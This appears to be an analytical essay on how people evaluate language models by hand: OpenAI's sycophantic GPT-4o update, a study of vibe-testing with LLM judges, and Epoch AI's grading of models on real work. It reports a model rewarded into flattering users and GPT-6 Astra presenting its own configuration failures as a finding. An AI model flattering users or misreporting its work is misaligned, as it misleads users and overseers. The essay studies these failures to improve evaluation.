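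OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release, and calls these sessions "vibe checks". Some testers said the updated model "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Despite these few people's impressions, OpenAI released the update because it had good test results and users in the trial liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

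The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because training had rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up clicks and the trial counted those clicks as one sign of success. A model that has learned to please people in the moment will do well on both. Users also rate an answer before they see the results of following it, so someone whose bad idea gets an enthusiastic reply may click thumbs-up and regret it a month later. Average scores can also rise when most users like the answers slightly more, even if a few get much worse advice.

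### What OpenAI changed, and what one incident can prove

OpenAI said it would now treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a release. It committed to acting on testers' impressions even when A/B results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers could try some models early and give direct feedback. Volunteers can explain what bothers them, which users can't do with a thumbs-down, but they are probably not typical users. OpenAI didn't say how many testers would have to object, or how strongly, to stop a release.

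The incident shows that readers can notice a problem that automated tests and a user trial both miss. We can't tell from it how often testers are right, because nobody writes a post-mortem when testers object to a good model.

Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers object to 80% of the faulty ones. The chance that an update they object to is faulty then depends on how often they also object to sound updates.

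| Sound updates that testers object to | Chance that an objection points to a serious fault |
|---|---|
| 5% | 64% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 40% | 18% |

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. Testers' doubts in April should have counted for little if they had found most of those updates slightly off, but for a lot if they had never complained before. OpenAI's account doesn't include that history or the number of testers who had doubts. OpenAI also wrote it afterward, when a vague remark about tone was easy to read as a warning.

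Even a row with 18% might justify a closer look, given how many people used ChatGPT. OpenAI could have investigated what the testers had noticed, although it described its decision as a choice between releasing and withholding the update. For example, staff could have written 50 messages in which a user proposes something rash or wants agreement, collected answers from the old and new versions, and had readers pick the more honest answer without knowing which version it came from. Fifty prompts are enough to detect a 70% win rate, and a change that users noticed over a weekend was probably at least that large.

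### How users test models for themselves

Itzhak and colleagues used a survey and a collection of public reports to study vibe-testing, the informal version of what OpenAI's testers did professionally. They recruited 51 volunteers on sites such as X and Reddit. Nearly all had a technical background, about half of them in AI, and 92% used AI tools every day. In the survey, 82% said they had vibe-tested a model, and 86% said they had encountered a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

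The 95% interval for that 86% runs from about 74% to 93%, but how the researchers recruited volunteers matters more, because people who answer a survey about testing AI models are likely to have opinions about benchmarks. The researchers also asked whether this had ever happened, so someone who has tried 30 models could answer yes because of one surprise. The figure therefore doesn't show how often scores mislead people. It also doesn't show whether the score or the person's impression was more accurate.

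The volunteers' other answers suggest that vibe-testers mostly want correct answers too, but add criteria that benchmarks leave out. Their most common methods were trying tasks from their own work and comparing models side by side. When asked how they judge an answer, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% how well it fits their workflow. When asked what benchmarks fail to measure, they most often chose workflow and style fit.

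For their second source, the researchers gathered 40 public comparisons from YouTube reviews, Reddit threads, blogs and news articles. Each comparison had to name specific models, describe at least one concrete test, and explain in words what the reviewer thought of the answers. The researchers used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which they had chosen by vibe-testing, to pick out each passage in which a reviewer judged a model on a particular input. People then checked the passages and removed false positives.

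Next they labelled each passage with the task, the models and the reviewer's criteria. They had the language models group similar criteria, so that "answer clarity" and "clear output" both became "clarity", and separately made their own lists. They merged the two sets of lists over several rounds and then used the merged lists to relabel every passage.

They ended up with seven dimensions for what people test and 11 for how they judge. The first group includes the type of task, how complicated it is, how much real-world context the prompt gives, how tight its constraints are, and how much it leaves unsaid. The second includes correctness, clarity, tone, fit with the user's workflow, how much effort an answer takes to read, and whether the user feels in control.

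These dimensions are useful terms for describing a hand review, but 40 selected comparisons can't show how common each one is. Writers who publish comparisons may also test models differently from people who try a few prompts and pick a model.

### The same coding problems for four kinds of user

Itzhak and colleagues then tested whether these differences change which model wins. They took 100 Python problems from each of two benchmarks, MBPP+ and HumanEval+, and wrote profiles of four users: a beginner student, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher and an advanced developer. Each profile described what the user tends to ask for and weighted each quality of an answer from 1 to 5.

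A language model rewrote every problem as that user might have put it. As a control, the researchers made neutral rewrites that changed the wording without adding anything about the user, for instance by putting "Perform the following task:" in front. Two models answered each version. If only one answer passed the benchmark's tests, it won. Otherwise, LLM judges compared the answers on each quality from the user's point of view, and the researchers combined those verdicts using the profile's weights to pick a winner.

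The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller open model from the same company, on the MBPP+ problems.

| User profile | Original prompts | Neutral rewrites | Personalised rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner student | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

For the beginner, personalising the prompts turned a near-total loss for GPT-5.1 into a clear win. The neutral rewrites barely changed the result, so rewording alone didn't cause the shift. With 100 problems, chance can't explain it either.

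The first column may be even more striking, because its prompts are the same for all four users. Changing only the judging criteria moves GPT-5.1's win rate from 1% to 91%. GPT-5.1 won only 1% of the comparisons for the intermediate learner and lost about 8% for the advanced developer, so correctness can have decided at most about 9% of them. In the rest, both answers were right, or occasionally both were wrong, and the judges chose on grounds such as clarity and tone.

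The researchers read the answers and found that GPT-5.1 tended to give a short solution, while GPT-OSS-20B explained things at length, like a tutor. A judge playing a beginner preferred the longer explanations. When the prompt asked for what a beginner needs, GPT-5.1 presumably explained more, and its disadvantage disappeared. For the advanced developer, personalising the prompt instead cut GPT-5.1's lead from 91% to 58%.

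On the original prompts, the beginner and developer profiles each strongly favoured a different model. Averaging their results would have given a win rate of 47%, which looks like a tie.

Personalising the prompts changed the results for some of the other pairs of models but not all. For the beginner, it raised GPT-5.1's win rate against the older GPT-4o from 9% to 94%. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's leading model, won 48% against Gemma 3 4B, a tiny open model, on the original prompts and 93% on the personalised ones. But Qwen3-32B won 54% against the smaller Qwen3-14B on both sets of prompts. The two Qwen models may be too similar in style for the wording of the prompt to affect the win rate.

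These results come from single-turn coding problems, and language models carried out every step. The panel that compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-OSS-20B consisted of those two models and Qwen3-14B. Self-preference could have affected the win rates, but it could explain the swing only if it varied with the prompt. GPT-5.1 also wrote personalised prompts that it later answered. To address this, the researchers had Qwen3-32B write them instead and saw mostly similar trends.

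In a small human check, six graduate students each judged 12 comparisons from a pool of 32. Itzhak and colleagues had kept the answers short and picked only comparisons on which at least two LLM judges agreed. On the original prompts, the students agreed with the judges 89% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. Agreement was lower on the personalised prompts, but there were only eight of them, and the researchers call that part inconclusive. The students saw only the pairs with GPT-4o and Gemma, so no human checked the comparisons between GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B.

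The rise from 3% to 77% is therefore good evidence that LLM judges are very sensitive to how a prompt describes the user, but weaker evidence about real beginners, who might not want a tutor at all. To test whether vibe-testing works, researchers could record which model people prefer after trying a few of their own tasks, give them both models for a month, and see which one they still use.

### Epoch AI's hand grading

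Epoch AI's graders were closer to real users because they judged work they would otherwise have done themselves. The idea goes back to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, which proposed picking tasks that people regularly do at work and tracking how well AI does them. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried this on his own job, and the models failed every task.

Epoch later extended this to other jobs in the organisation. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round in October with six models and 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task with no human help.

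*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores a model's work on a task by the share of rubric items it meets. The rubric lists what Epoch would require of an employee's work on that task, and at 100% Epoch would be willing to hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, and on every task the work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it.

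Some of the failures would be hard for an automated test to catch. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the tested models. A judge looking for a clear, well-supported finding might have given GPT-6 Astra credit for it. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart cluttered with information, while an Epoch designer made a simple one.

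In November, Epoch graded six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

Two models can tie on an index and still differ in particular skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares the previous versions. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Astra set a record in mathematics and trailed Fable 164 to 167 in software engineering. Office tasks could depend on abilities that count for little in the index, and judgement and layout are hard to benchmark.

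### How firm is the 17-point gap?

If the November round was about as large as October's, the gap is based on roughly 11 tasks with one attempt each. If we count only which model did better on each task, two equally good models would split 11 tasks at least as unevenly as 9 to 2 about 6.5% of the time. Fable 5.2 would have to do better on at least ten of the 11 to meet the usual 5% threshold for significance.

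Taking the sizes of the differences into account makes better use of the data. With 11 tasks, a 17-point lead exceeds its margin of error if the lead varies from task to task with a standard deviation below about 25 points. A lead of 42 points on half the tasks and a deficit of 8 on the other half would be right at that limit. But the tasks come from only five areas, and a model that is bad at one graphic design task is likely to be bad at another. If each area counts as a single observation, the lead exceeds its margin of error only if the standard deviation of the areas' average differences is below about 14 points. The gap could well be real, but there are too few tasks to determine how large it is.

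The results are also uncertain because there was only one attempt per task. It would take further attempts to know whether GPT-6 Astra tends to choose limits badly or did so only this once.

Comparing scores across rounds is also risky. Two successive versions of Astra scored 65%, while Fable rose from 65% to 82%. This suggests that the whole gap comes from improvement in Claude only if Epoch kept the same tasks and applied its rubric equally strictly both times. Epoch does change its tasks, and it dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try. This is a sensible way to keep the test difficult, but it lowers Fable's average relative to its rivals' because the task was removed for being one Fable does well.

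The gap also depends on counting rubric items. Both models scored zero on whether Epoch could hand over a task completely. The items may also differ a lot in difficulty. Hong and colleagues point out that models can suggest promising research directions but struggle to turn them into usable experiments, so the first 65% of a rubric may be much easier than the rest.

Another benchmark of work tasks ranks the same two models in the opposite order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance, law and biology, though they found it bad at software engineering. The research firm SemiAnalysis built the tasks with 14 specialist companies. The benchmark is many times larger than Epoch's, but it measures something different, and a company that needs charts and short reports may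 still be better off with Fable. Neither result supports the general claim that one model is better at "real work".

### Whether the graders knew whose work they were reading

Hong and colleagues don't state in their summary of the October round how many people graded each piece of work or whether graders knew which model had produced it. Both matter because many of the requirements call for judgement. If graders expected more from one model, they would have to give it the benefit of the doubt on about one rubric item in six for that bias alone to create a 17-point gap. That much bias is implausible for items such as whether a calculation is correct, but less so for whether a chart communicates well.

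Hiding the names would be harder in the comparison with human work, because Epoch staff know their colleagues' style and a cluttered chart next to a clean one may reveal who made each. They also wrote the standard, so work that looks like Epoch's has an advantage. That is fair if the aim is to find out whether Epoch can use the work, but it biases any measure of general quality towards Epoch's own staff.

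This bears on another November result, reported by Hong, in which models preferred their own output to better human work. The claim depends on people at Epoch being right that the human work was better. The result is plausible because judges favour their own writing in other studies, but a preference for AI text isn't always a bias. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Harvard working paper on feedback for unpublished research papers. An AI judge preferred the AI-written reviews to those of well-paid experts in the large majority of cases, and so did former journal editors who didn't know which was which. Without the editors' agreement, the judge's preference would have looked like self-preference.

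A direct test at Epoch would be to show people from a similar organisation the model's work and the employee's work, with the names removed, and ask which they would rather publish. If they also chose the employee's work, the case for self-preference would be much stronger.

### Making hand review more dependable

A reviewer should choose the prompts before seeing any answers. A reviewer who makes them up along the way may, often without noticing, keep going until a favourite model does well. The prompts should resemble what the intended users ask, including how much those users explain about themselves, since changing that alone reversed the result in the vibe-testing experiment. To compare models over time, the reviewer also has to keep the same prompts, or at least report results for old and new prompts separately.

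Next, someone other than the readers should remove the models' names and shuffle the answers. Deleting sentences where a model identifies itself also helps. A model's usual style is harder to remove, so readers can write down which model they think wrote each answer. If they guess right much more often than chance, the comparison wasn't blind, and the reviewer should trust small differences less.

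Readers' standards also drift. In *Eight reports, one bar*, Schipper (2026) describes judging eight entries in an AI safety competition, seven of them in one long evening. He wrote down what he was looking for before he started, but later found, using a script, that his standard had still dropped by three quarters of a level. Suppose a reader's standard falls steadily by that much over eight answers, four from each of two models. If the reader finishes one model before starting the other, the second scores about 0.43 of a level higher on average, even if its answers are no better. Alternating the models removes most of this advantage, and rereading the first few answers at the end shows whether the standard has moved.

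Several readers are better than one, but they don't all need to read everything. Three people with time for 60 comparisons each could all judge the same 60 prompts. Or they could share 20 and divide another 120, which covers 140 prompts and reduces the margin of error from about 13 points to 8. The shared prompts give a rough measure of how far the readers agree. If they disagree, as Guanaco's developers did, it is worth finding out why before averaging their verdicts. If the reason is that they have different needs, their results should stay separate.

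Written criteria let us compare readers' judgments and explain a verdict afterwards. They work best when they are concrete, like the MultiChallenge question about nuts, but they cover only faults someone has thought of. OpenAI's testers had no criterion for a model that was too agreeable, and a strict form might have left no room even for their remark that it felt off.

Hand review therefore also needs some unscripted conversation, with space for comments that fit no criterion. A comment such as "slightly off" is a reason to write new prompts that test for the suspected fault, so that readers can count how often it occurs. If a team also records before release each objection and who made it, and later notes whether the model had a problem, it will gradually learn how often its testers are right.
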